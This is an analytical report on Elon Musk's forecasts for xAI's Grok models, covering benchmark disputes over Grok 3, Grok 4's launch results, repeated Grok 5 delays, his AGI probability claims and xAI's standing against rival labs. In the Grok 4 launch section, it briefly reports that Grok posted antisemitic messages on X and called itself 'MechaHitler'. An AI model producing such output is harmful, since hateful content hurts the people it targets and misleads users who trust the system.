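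Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only done what OpenAI did. He was partly right. OpenAI had put both kinds of score in one chart, but according to Data Phoenix it did so to show that o3-mini with one attempt beat the older o1 even when o1 had 64. xAI gave the extra attempts to the model it was promoting. In xAI's defence, it did publish the single-attempt scores in its announcement. Others in the discussion argued that a comparison is fair only if it accounts for how much computing each model uses per answer. That is true, but it makes xAI's chart look worse, since 64 attempts use about 64 times as much computing as one.

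The corrected ranking isn't strong evidence either. With 30 problems, the gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 mini is about a problem and a half. *MathArena* (2025), an independent project that runs models on new competitions, gave each model four attempts at every problem and averaged the results. On AIME 2025, o3-mini scored 86.7% and Grok 3 mini 81.7%, with margins of error of more than six points on both. On HMMT, a harder university-run competition from the same month, Grok 3 mini scored 74.2% and o3-mini 67.5%. Their averages over the two competitions are within a point of each other. *Grok 3 Scales Up* also reports that Grok 3 mini, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini on three other tests of maths, science and coding.

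xAI seems to have matched OpenAI's best *small* reasoning model, a remarkable result for such a young company, and then published a chart that made this look like a clear win.

xAI also left OpenAI's full o3 off the chart. OpenAI had announced the model, with scores clearly above Grok 3's, but had not released it. Comparing only released models is reasonable, and this report judges the forecasts the same way, so o3 doesn't count against Musk. But it may explain why xAI was in a hurry. Mowshowitz thought Musk wanted to claim the title of smartest model in the short time before o3 and GPT-4.5 came out.

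### How long Grok 3 was first

Grok 3 was alone at the top of LMArena for about two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, and the following week it entered LMArena in first place in most categories, as Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported.

Grok 3 remained close behind until 25 March, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place by a wide margin. Sharma (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, puts its lead over the nearest rivals, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, at 40 points, twice Grok 3's lead at launch. Even if Grok 3 is counted as sharing first place with GPT-4.5 through most of March, it spent only five weeks at the top. Soon afterwards an updated GPT-4o also passed it, with 1406 points to Grok 3's 1402, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* (2025).

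Epoch AI dates Grok 3 to 9 April, when it ranked sixth of 102 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. By that dating, it was never first. This understates the model's standing a little, because subscribers had had access since February and two of its strongest competitors came out in between. Epoch AI's current estimates still put it slightly ahead of GPT-4.5, at 138 to 136.

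People who tried Grok 3 at launch mostly placed it among the best models, but did not agree that it was the best. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was given early access and tested it for about two hours. He thought it was around the level of o1-pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month model, and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, and he called xAI's speed in reaching that level unprecedented. Mowshowitz collected many more reactions and found that people typically thought Grok 3 was very good but mostly not the best tool for a given job. He wrote that it had clearly exceeded his expectations and the market's, but not Musk's promises.

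### "By every metric"

xAI had not released Grok 3 by 31 December 2024, so the July forecast missed its deadline. Seven weeks later, the claim was true on LMArena, the best-known public ranking of the time, but false on SimpleQA by xAI's own figures, and false on AIME 2025 when each model had one attempt. Under the rules set out earlier, the forecast counts as met late and only on some measures.

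Musk probably didn't mean "every metric" literally. No model leads on everything, so on that reading the forecast could not have come true. It also fails if he meant that Grok 3 would clearly be the best model overall, because a 20-point lead in a popularity vote and a rough tie with o1-pro are not a clear lead. The most generous reading that the evidence supports is that Grok 3 would be among the two or three best models available, which it was by February 2025.

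xAI's models still improved a lot. Their scores on GPQA without reasoning rose from 35.9% in March 2024 to 56.0% in August and 75.4% in February 2025. Someone who believed Musk's 2024 posts but added two or three months would have predicted xAI's position in early 2025 more accurately than someone who dismissed them as pure hype.

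## Grok 3.5 and Grok 4 in 2025

When Musk launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it "the smartest AI in the world", and for about four weeks he had a good case. The independent evidence fits this claim better than any of his earlier ones about Grok. He was less accurate about dates, having promised Grok 3.5 for that spring, and it never came out under that name.

### Grok 3.5

Musk confirmed the name Grok 3.5 in April 2025, on a livestream of himself playing a video game. He said the model was coming "soonish", with "a lot of significant upgrades", according to Republic World's *Elon Musk Hints Grok 3.5 With 'Significant Upgrades' Is Coming Soon* (2025). On 29 April, he said subscribers to SuperGrok, xAI's paid plan, would get it "next week", and that it would answer questions about rocket engines or electrochemistry by reasoning from first principles, according to Buntz's *Musk teases Grok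 3.5, AI model that reasons from 'first principles'* (2025).

Grok 3.5 was not released that week, which ended on 11 May. On 12 May Musk wrote that it was "still too rough around the edges" and needed "another week or so" (quoted in LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 Launch Delayed by xAI*). In June he still described it as a future model, which he planned to use to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", and LatestLY quotes him wondering whether to call it Grok 4 instead.

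At the end of June, Musk skipped Grok 3.5 and said he expected to release Grok 4 shortly after 4 July, following one more round of training for a coding model. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased AI features, suspected that xAI had changed its plans after OpenAI and Google released major new models. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so this forecast was right.

Either Grok 4 was Grok 3.5 renamed, and came out 59 days after the first deadline, or Grok 3.5 never came out. In both cases Musk missed a date that was at most 12 days away when he gave it, for a model he could presumably try himself. Holding back a rough model was sensible, and the only downside for him was the missed date. But the miss means that a short horizon and inside knowledge don't make his release dates reliable.

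### The launch of Grok 4

Musk presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream the day after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Nobody on the stream mentioned the posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Musk first called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", a few minutes later "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that "better than Ph.D. level". He limited the last claim to academic questions but added "no exceptions", and he conceded that the model might sometimes lack common sense (PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025)).

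The first of these claims is much easier to defend than the last. No graduate student knows a hundred disciplines, so a model that is decent at all of them can outperform every student "simultaneously" and still be worse at chemistry than a chemist. To be better than PhD level in every subject, it must also outperform the chemist at chemistry.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before, on the company's Colossus cluster. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. xAI also sold a $300-a-month version, Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same question in parallel and compares their findings.

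### The test results

"Smartest AI in the world" was a claim about the day of the launch, so outsiders could check it at once.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Closest rivals in July 2025 | Grok 4's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | highest score | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, slightly behind | 1st |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, o3 21% | 1st |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 38.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 26.9%, o3 24.9% | 1st |
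| ARC-AGI-2 | about 16% | Claude Opus 4, about 8.6% | 1st |
| METR's time horizon | 1 h 50 min | o3, about 1 h 30 min | 1st |
| LMArena, text | – | Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place | 3rd |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 147.1 | o3-pro, less than half a point ahead | level with o3, behind o3-pro |

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which cover more than 100 disciplines. The scores without tools come from The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model*, and those with tools (web search and the ability to run code) come from Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. With this many questions, chance would typically shift the gap between two models by about 1.2 points, so Grok 4's lead of 3.8 points without tools is probably real. Chance has much less effect here than in the 30-question competition that caused the argument over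 Grok 3. However, xAI ran the tests itself, and its results were not yet on the exam's own leaderboard when Scientific American looked.

xAI was again a little too eager with its best number. It announced that Grok 4 Heavy was the first model to score 50% on the exam. The figure behind this, 50.7%, is for the questions that contain only text. On the full exam, Heavy scored 44.4%. xAI did name the subset further down the same page, and the ordinary Grok 4 was ahead of its rivals anyway, so the exaggeration was hardly necessary.

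The result on ARC-AGI-2 is the most convincing. Each puzzle in this test requires working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, so memorised facts are of little use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, confirmed the score by running Grok 4 on puzzles that xAI had no access to. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American that it had approved the slide xAI showed at the launch. Grok 4 failed about five puzzles in six, but nearly doubled the previous best score for a commercial model.

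Artificial Analysis also ran its own tests, and Grok 4 narrowly led its Intelligence Index. Grok 4 beat Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro on graduate-level science questions, but it only tied for first on MMLU-Pro and was behind on two coding tests, SciCode and HumanEval, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. METR's figure is also favourable, but a lead of about 20 minutes is small given the method's wide margins of error.

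Grok 4 did less well with LMArena's voters. In *Elon Musk Said Grok 4 Was the "Smartest AI in the World"*, Al-Sibai reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o tied for second, and Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 tied for third. She adds that researchers had recently accused the site of ranking models unfairly, and calls this perhaps Grok's "only saving grace". But LMArena had also been the best evidence that Grok 3 was first in February, so anyone who discounts the ranking to defend Grok 4 has to discount it for Grok 3 as well.

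Grok 4 never led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI ranks OpenAI's o3-pro first from 10 June to 7 August. But the difference between the two is tiny, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Grok 4 is 144.7 to 153.7, so it is fairer to call the result a tie than a defeat.

People who used Grok 4 for work had mixed opinions. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the training company DataCamp, found it strong in maths and programming, but it fell short when he asked it to analyse a 170-page PDF. Other users reported simple coding mistakes that Claude or Gemini would not have made. These shortcomings do not fit the claim that Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions".

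Grok 4 was first on two of the four general measures (the Intelligence Index and METR's time horizon), practically tied for first on Epoch AI's index, and third on LMArena. It also led on two of the hardest single tests. As with Grok 3, Musk's claim was true on only some measures, but the measures that supported it this time were harder and more independent. He was right if "smartest" means best at difficult academic questions and abstract puzzles.

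### GPT-5 and the end of the lead

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 days after Grok 4. "The lead doesn't last for long" was already a common saying in the industry, and Goldman (2025) opened *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* with it that afternoon. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes ended Grok 4's lead on METR's measure. METR had added Grok 4 to its list only on 20 July, so that lead had been public for less than three weeks. GPT-5 also entered Epoch AI's index in first place, with 150 points. Grok 4's narrow lead on the Intelligence Index probably ended at about the same time.

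Grok 4 still matched or beat GPT-5 on some benchmarks. It led on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 scored only 9.9%, and on the easier ARC-AGI-1, by about 68% to 65.7%. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* notes that Grok 4 cost far more to run, at $2 to $4 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle compared with 73 cents for GPT-5. The two were about level on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and Grok 4 led by a point on GPQA's science questions, 87% to 86%, in the comparison on Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page.

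Grok 4 held its lead longest on ARC-AGI-2, where it was ahead of OpenAI's models for about 90 days, until GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to 7 October, scored 18%. Depending on the measure, Grok 4 was first for three months, for about four weeks, or not at all.

A delay can keep a model from ranking first, as well as making it late. Grok 4 came out four weeks before GPT-5, a shorter gap than Grok 3.5's delay. If xAI had released Grok 4 five weeks later with the same scores, it would have come out after GPT-5 and never led on METR's measure.

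The comparison with GPT-5 also bears on Musk's argument from computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels both figures speculative. More chips surely helped xAI catch up, but if these estimates are anywhere near right, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power as OpenAI to train a model slightly weaker than the one OpenAI released a month later.

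### Grok 4.1

By November 2025, Grok 4 had dropped from third to 33rd on LMArena. On 17 November xAI released Grok 4.1, which immediately took first place with 1483 points in its reasoning mode. Without reasoning, it scored 1465 and placed second. TestingCatalog reported that the reasoning mode was 31 points above any other company's model. That was a bigger lead than Grok 3 had at its launch.

Grok 4.1 held first place for about a day, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The new model took first place with about 1501 points and pushed the two versions of Grok 4.1 down to second and third, according to The Day After AI's *Grok 4.1 Launch*. It also entered Epoch AI's index in first place, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page.

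xAI reached first place on at least some measures with Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, but it didn't hold first place broadly for more than a few weeks with any of them. A lab needs one very good model and a gap in its rivals' release schedules to reach first place, but to stay there it has to release something better before each rival's next release, and xAI had at least three strong rivals. Grok 4.1 came out 131 days after Grok 4. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

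On 25 November, with Grok in second place behind Gemini, Musk wrote that this was "not bad for now", and in another post that "Grok should hit rank 1 by Jan". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'* reproduces both posts. The forecast was more specific than most of his because it included a rank and a month, and the first post makes it fairly clear that he meant the LMArena ranking.

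The forecast appears to have missed. Grok 4.1 was about 20 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and a model's rating moves very little after thousands of votes, so Grok would have needed a new version to pass it. Grok 5, the next big release, did not come out in January. Grok 4.1 slid down the ranking as other labs added models. *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), from the research team at the bank MUFG, lists it twentieth on 8 April 2026. By 23 July, no Grok model was in the top five, which consisted of four Claude models and one from Meta (MUFG, *AI Weekly 7 24 Global AI LM Rankings*, 2026).

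### The forecast of scientific discovery

At the Grok 4 launch, Musk also forecast when Grok would discover new technologies. He admitted that it had "not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", but said this was "just a matter of time". According to TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update*, he said Grok would likely discover new technologies by the end of 2025, and that he would be "shocked" if it had not done so by the end of 2026.

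Sources differ on when Musk expected Grok to discover new physics. Scientific American gives the date as possibly by the end of 2026, while *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) gives it as within two years, which would be by July 2027.

Judging this forecast requires deciding what counts as new technology or new physics. A slightly faster way to sort a list is a new technology in some sense, and a chatbot can produce many untested physical theories. A reasonable standard would be that the central idea came from Grok rather than its user, and that specialists outside xAI accept it as new and useful (or, for physics, new and correct).

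By that standard, the first date passed without success, because Grok had no well-documented invention by 31 December 2025. Grok 4.1, released six weeks earlier, improved emotional intelligence, creative writing and factual accuracy, which are useful in a chatbot but far from new technology. Musk had said only that a discovery by then was likely, so this miss counts less against him than one in 2026 would. He was much more confident about the second date, which was still 25 days away on 6 December 2026.

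Grok 4's exam results were not strong evidence for Musk's forecast of new technologies within six months. Every question on Humanity's Last Exam has an answer that its author already knew, and a grader can mark it in seconds. Researchers work on questions nobody has answered yet, and a large part of their work is finding a question worth asking. A model that gets a quarter of such an exam right without tools may well be a good assistant to a scientist, but Musk offered little evidence that it would lead to new technologies except the speed at which Grok's scores had been rising.

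## The repeated forecasts for Grok 5

Musk has postponed Grok 5 for longer than any earlier Grok model. In August 2025 he promised it by the end of that year. It still wasn't out on 6 December 2026, 340 days after that deadline. Grok 3 was 48 days late. Musk also made large claims about Grok 5, including that it had a chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Independent describes as matching or surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks.

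### How the date moved

Musk made the first forecast within about a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5* quotes him as writing that Grok 5 would be "out before the end of this year" and "crushingly good".

Musk's end-of-2025 date for Grok 5 seemed reasonable given xAI's usual pace, but xAI hadn't begun training the model. Grok 3 had come out 188 days after Grok 2, and Grok 4 had followed 142 days later. The end of 2025 was 175 days after Grok 4. Kanchwala (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5*, took the date as a sign that xAI was aiming for a new Grok roughly every six months. According to Briefly's *Elon Musk reiterates shocking xAI detail, and hints at an upcoming monster*, Musk wrote in September that training would start in a few weeks, which left about three months to train, refine and test the model.

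On 14 November 2025, at Baron Capital's annual investment conference, Musk moved the release of Grok 5 to the first quarter of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* reports that he also said the model was already in training. He announced the delay 47 days before the original deadline, which was more notice than he gave for Grok 3.5.

Grok 5 did not come out in the first quarter of 2026. Basenor's *Grok's Roadmap*, a post on a retailer's blog, mentions a second-quarter target that was also missed, but it doesn't quote Musk, so the table below omits that target.

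On SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August 2026, Musk said that Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year", according to the transcript from SpaceX (2026). A year earlier, he had used almost the same words to forecast a release before the end of 2025.

The latest date comes from an exchange on 10 November, when a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said it couldn't and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in another two to three months, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). That would be between 10 January and 10 February 2027.

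Each forecast in the table replaces the one above it. The slip is the time from 31 December 2025 to the last day the new forecast allowed.

| Forecast made | Promised release | Total slip | Releases before the next forecast included |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | By 31 December 2025 | – | No new version number |
| 14 November 2025 | By 31 March 2026 | 3 months | Grok 4.1 (17 November 2025), Grok 4.3 beta (17 April 2026), Grok 4.5 (July 2026) |
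| 4 August 2026 | By 31 December 2026 | 12 months | Grok 4.6 (August 2026), Grok 4.7 (21 September 2026) |
| 10 November 2026 | By 10 February 2027 | 13 months | Grok 4.8, still in beta on 6 December 2026 |

The first two forecasts failed. The third is open until 31 December, but the range of dates in Musk's newest forecast begins after that, so he seems to have given up on the third forecast.

Musk's first forecast put Grok 5 about 145 days away. His second put it 137 days away and his third 149, so the expected release came no closer in a year. The November forecast is shorter, at 92 days, which may mean that SpaceXAI is now close to finishing. But over the 459 days from the first forecast to the last, the expected release came only 53 days closer. A straight line through those figures would put Grok 5 in early 2029, though that isn't a serious prediction, because SpaceXAI can choose when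 to call a model Grok 5.

Musk's forecasts for Grok 5 are harder to judge because he can choose which model gets that name. He skipped Grok 3.5 and released Grok 4 instead. He could give the Grok 5 name to a smaller model to meet a date, or release the model he described under another name. Each forecast therefore has to be judged on both its date and his description of the model.

### Six trillion parameters, or ten

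At the Baron conference, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and more of them generally let a model learn more. Six trillion would be twice as many as in Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The model would also handle text, images, video and audio in one system.

On 8 April 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2, the company's newer computing cluster in Memphis, was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. As 新智元 points out, the company still hasn't published Grok 5's final size or how much computing power was used to train it.

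Even a confirmed 6 trillion wouldn't settle how much bigger Grok 5 is in practice. R&D World repeats a rumour that it is a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which only some of the parameters work on any given piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed for the main training run is

6 × active parameters × pieces of training text

where a piece is a word or part of one. A 6-trillion model that uses 5% of its parameters at a time has 300 billion active ones, and so does a 3-trillion model that uses 10%. Trained on the same text, they would need about the same computing power. Without the active share and the amount of text, the headline size says little about the scale of the training.

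The models released instead of Grok 5 were mostly smaller than Grok 4. *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (IANS, 2026) gives 1.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.5, half the figure for Grok 4 a year earlier. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT之家, gives 2.5 trillion for Grok 4.8. If these figures are right, the company improved its models for more than a year without making them larger. This is good engineering, but it weakens the case that size will put Grok 5 in front.

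### What is known about the training

Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 was in training, and a year later it still wasn't finished. A single training run is unlikely to have taken that long. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications, cites Musk's estimate that pre-training takes about two months for the 10-trillion-parameter model. Pre-training is the first and largest phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If that run was under way by 8 April, it should have ended by about mid-June. Reinforcement learning, safety tests and work to make the model affordable to run come next, but six months is a long time for these steps at a company that was releasing other models every month or two.

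The most likely explanation is that the company restarted Grok 5 at least once or dropped the original version. It hasn't confirmed this, but two of Musk's later statements suggest it.

The first is about data. On the August call he said that SpaceX "will be incorporating" everything it had recorded in about 25 years into Grok 5's training, which he expected to make Grok "by far the best engineer". That would be a large addition to a model that had supposedly been in training since the previous autumn. A company can add data late, as happened with Grok 4.5, but he described this data as central to the model.

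The second is about software. In December 2026 Musk said that a team including engineers from Starlink and Starship had spent six to eight months rewriting, in C and C++, the company's software for training, reinforcement learning and inference (running a finished model). Grok 4.8 was training on the new software in September, so the rewrite probably began in the first months of 2026, just when Grok 5 was due. It would make sense to hold back the biggest and most expensive run until the new software was ready.

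It is harder to establish how much hardware Grok 5 uses. Reports in late 2025 said it was training on about 200,000 GPUs, while BestHub, a weak source, put the number in Colossus 2 at 550,000 the following spring. Many of the chips there do other work, so the size of the cluster greatly overstates the computing power Grok 5 gets. According to 新智元, SpaceX's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show that Colossus 2 also serves Anthropic, under agreements for about 325,000 GPUs. Musk told analysts in August that the share of computing power used to train Grok would fall over time, and that he expected it to be "maybe 10%". That would be 200 megawatts of the 2 gigawatts SpaceX plans to have by the end of 2026.

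### The 10% chance of AGI

On 17 September 2025 Musk wrote that he now thought xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, and that he had never thought so before. TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* reproduces the post. The Independent reported this as a claim that Grok 5 *will* reach AGI, though it quoted his actual words later in the article. On 18 October Musk put the probability at "10% and rising", according to TeslaMagz.

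If Grok 5 comes out and plainly isn't AGI, that won't show that Musk's 10% estimate was wrong, because he gave that outcome a 90% chance. It would also do little to favour a sceptic's estimate of 1% over his, since the sceptic gave the same outcome a 99% chance. If 29 independent events each had a 10% chance, the probability that none of them happened would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. There would be good statistical grounds for doubting someone's 10% estimates only after about that many failures in a row, and Musk has made one such estimate. A success would be much more informative, because Musk gave it ten times the probability that the sceptic did.

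His 10% estimate doesn't fit his other statements well. TeslaMagz also quotes him as adding that "Grok 5 will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". That unqualified prediction is inconsistent with a 10% chance unless being "indistinguishable" from AGI is far easier than being AGI. Four weeks after saying "10% and rising", he told the Baron conference that the chance was about 10%, so his estimate hadn't risen noticeably.

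In 2026 Musk stopped giving a probability. BestHub quotes an April post as "Grok 5 is AGI". On 14 September a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and Musk replied that it would be Grok 5. If Grok 5 falls short of AGI, that would be compatible with his 10% estimate but would refute these later statements. They are also hard to reconcile with the August earnings call, where he said that by the end of 2027 there might be nothing digital that AI couldn't do. That sounds a lot like AGI, but he dated it a year later than Grok 5.

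Nobody can judge whether Grok 5 is AGI until it is released, and the answer will also depend on the definition of AGI. TechRadar complains that companies keep adjusting their definitions to suit themselves. By The Independent's definition, Grok 5 isn't AGI if people still do even one cognitive task better, but Musk could reply that he meant something looser.

### Whether a late model can still lead

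Musk's best defence is that users care how good a model is when they get it, and a late model can still be the best. Grok 3 missed its date by seven weeks and still went to the top of LMArena. SpaceXAI has also had more computing power available during the delay, as SpaceX's total capacity grew from 400 megawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026. A training run that started this year could therefore be far larger than one that started last autumn.

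But rivals use the delay too. Suppose Grok 5 would have led by L points at the end of 2025, and that each month of delay improves it by s points while the best rival improves by r. After d months its lead is

L + (s − r) × d

If L is 5 points and Grok 5 gains half a point a month less than its best rival, it is 1.5 points behind after 13 months. At the same rate, Grok 3 would have lost less than one point during its seven-week delay. The defence therefore gets weaker as the delay gets longer, unless SpaceXAI is improving at least as fast as the leader.

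Musk's own comparisons don't suggest that SpaceX was leading in AI in the autumn of 2026. In September he placed Grok 4.7 about level with Claude Opus 5.0, and in November he conceded that Grok 4.8 was worse than Opus 5.5. Both Grok models are smaller than the planned Grok 5, so Grok 5 could still be a much bigger step. But Musk also told analysts in August that AI ages so quickly that a two-year-old system felt like a museum piece, and Grok 5 has already been delayed by nearly a year.

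Size may be losing some of its value as well. R&D World suggested that Grok 5 could mark the peak of "Naïve Scaling", its term for the belief that more parameters, data and computing power will reliably produce a better model. In early December 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which passes text through some of its layers repeatedly. With 750 billion parameters, it reportedly performs like a model of 2 to 3 trillion. Musk himself had said on the August call that smaller and smaller models were doing more and more amazing things. A 6-trillion-parameter model could still be strong, and SpaceXAI could use the same techniques in a model that large. But its size looks like a smaller advantage now than it did when Musk announced it in 2025.

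Musk's claims for Grok 5 have shrunk as the date has moved. In November 2025 he said it would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", on every metric without exception. By 14 September 2026 he was saying that it would *perhaps* surpass everything then available, and that Grok 4.9 might match Fable or GPT-6. Ten days later he forecast that SpaceX would reach that same level within two to three months. By 10 November he was saying only that Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5. That was still a high standard, since Opus 5.5 had ranked first on the Intelligence Index two weeks earlier, but it is a fixed one. In early December users were sharing demos that they attributed to an Opus 5.6, which Anthropic had not confirmed. If Anthropic releases a better model before February, Grok 5 could beat Opus 5.5 as Musk predicted and still not be the best model when it comes out.

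## The forecasts of early 2026 and the reversal on Anthropic

On 14 March 2026, with Grok 5 about to miss its second deadline, Musk wrote that xAI would catch up with the leading labs that year. He added that within about three years it would be so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second. By July he was calling Anthropic the leader, though he had earlier said it had no chance of winning.

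### Seven months behind

Musk was replying to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had estimated how far each AI developer trailed the leaders. Wildeford put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie for first. He estimated that xAI and Meta were about seven months behind, four Chinese companies nine months, and France's Mistral about a year and a half. Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026) describes the estimate as based on benchmarks and reporting.

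Wildeford also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who had written a day earlier that the race was now mainly between three companies. According to Blockchain News, Mollick pointed to weak benchmark results for Grok 4.2 and to Meta's decision to delay its next model after poor internal tests.

scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that "seven months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the trailing lab's current one. The forward-looking gap is how long the trailing lab will need to reach the leaders' current level, so estimating it requires a forecast. People usually mean the backward-looking gap, and an estimate based on benchmarks almost has to measure that one. Wildeford's figure therefore doesn't imply that xAI would catch up in seven months, or at all.

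The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check. Grok 4.3, released in beta on 17 April, scores 148.9. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over eight months earlier. But Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4.3's score is uncertain. At the top of the range, 155.3, the model would be about as good as GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the gap would be four months. Seven months is a sensible estimate, but it could easily be off by two or three in either direction.

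Wildeford's estimate is harder to reconcile with Grok 4.1's day in first place on LMArena, 17 November 2025. A lab that releases nothing falls one month further behind each month, so if xAI had been level with the leaders in November, it could have been at most four months behind in mid-March. If Wildeford was about right, xAI was already about three months behind when Grok 4.1 took first place, and LMArena's voters had made it look better than it was.

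Musk's answer set xAI a demanding pace. From 14 March to the end of the year is 9.6 months. If the leaders kept to their usual speed, they would add 9.6 months of progress in that time, and xAI would have to add the same amount plus the seven months it was missing:

(9.6 + 7) / 9.6 ≈ 1.7

xAI therefore had to improve about 1.7 times as fast as three of the best-funded labs in the world for the rest of the year. Musk gave no reason in his reply for expecting such a pace.

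The second half of the reply is a joke that contains a forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk* quotes the telescope line, and Teslarati gives the year as 2029. Since GPT-4 no lab has led for much more than three months, so even a clear six-month lead in 2029 would be unusual, though far smaller than the lead the joke describes.

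### Google in the West, China on Earth

On 19 March, five days after the exchange with Wildeford, Musk posted a different forecast, that Google would win the AI race in the West, China on Earth, and SpaceX in space. He did not elaborate. One reader asked how Google could win in the West if China won on Earth, and another asked whether he meant that Grok was already out of the race (NDTV's *Elon Musk Picks His Winners In The Global AI Race*).

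China could lead in AI on Earth as a whole while Google led in one part of it, just as a company can sell the most cars in the world without selling the most in France.

The second reader's question is harder to answer. xAI had belonged to SpaceX since February, so "SpaceX" in the post presumably includes Grok. If Grok will exceed every rival by an enormous margin within three years, it's hard to see what would be left for Google and China to win.

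The two posts could both be right if Google and China are ahead for now and SpaceX passes them later, but "win" is an odd word for a lead that is due to end by 2029.

It is better to suppose that Musk meant different things by being ahead. Google could have the most users in the West and China the most AI in use overall, while SpaceX had the most capable model. Musk had said the merger was meant to build data centres in orbit, which he expected to be the cheapest source of computing power for AI. In that case "winning in space" would mean owning the computers in orbit. But people on the ground could still use a model that runs there. If those computers gave SpaceX by far the best model, people in the West would have good reason to use it, and Google's win would be in doubt again.

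Both posts can be true only if the best model by a huge margin fails to win over most users on Earth, which seems unlikely. The simpler explanation is that Musk was answering a critic on 14 March and thinking aloud on 19 March, and didn't check whether the two posts were consistent. Readers can't learn his considered view of xAI's chances that spring from either post.

The post of 19 March also has no deadline or measure, so it can't be proved wrong. The part about SpaceX is close to true by default, since few other companies could put data centres in orbit. More interestingly, Musk named neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, although Wildeford had just put both level with Google.

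### The rebuilding of xAI

On 12 March, two days before he promised to catch up, Musk posted that xAI was "not built right first time around" and was being "rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that Guodong Zhang, a co-founder who oversaw image generation, announced his departure the same day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributes the rebuilding to xAI's failure to make a coding tool that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

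xAI's own staff seem to have agreed about the coding. In April some of them were using Claude instead of Grok to write code, and some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

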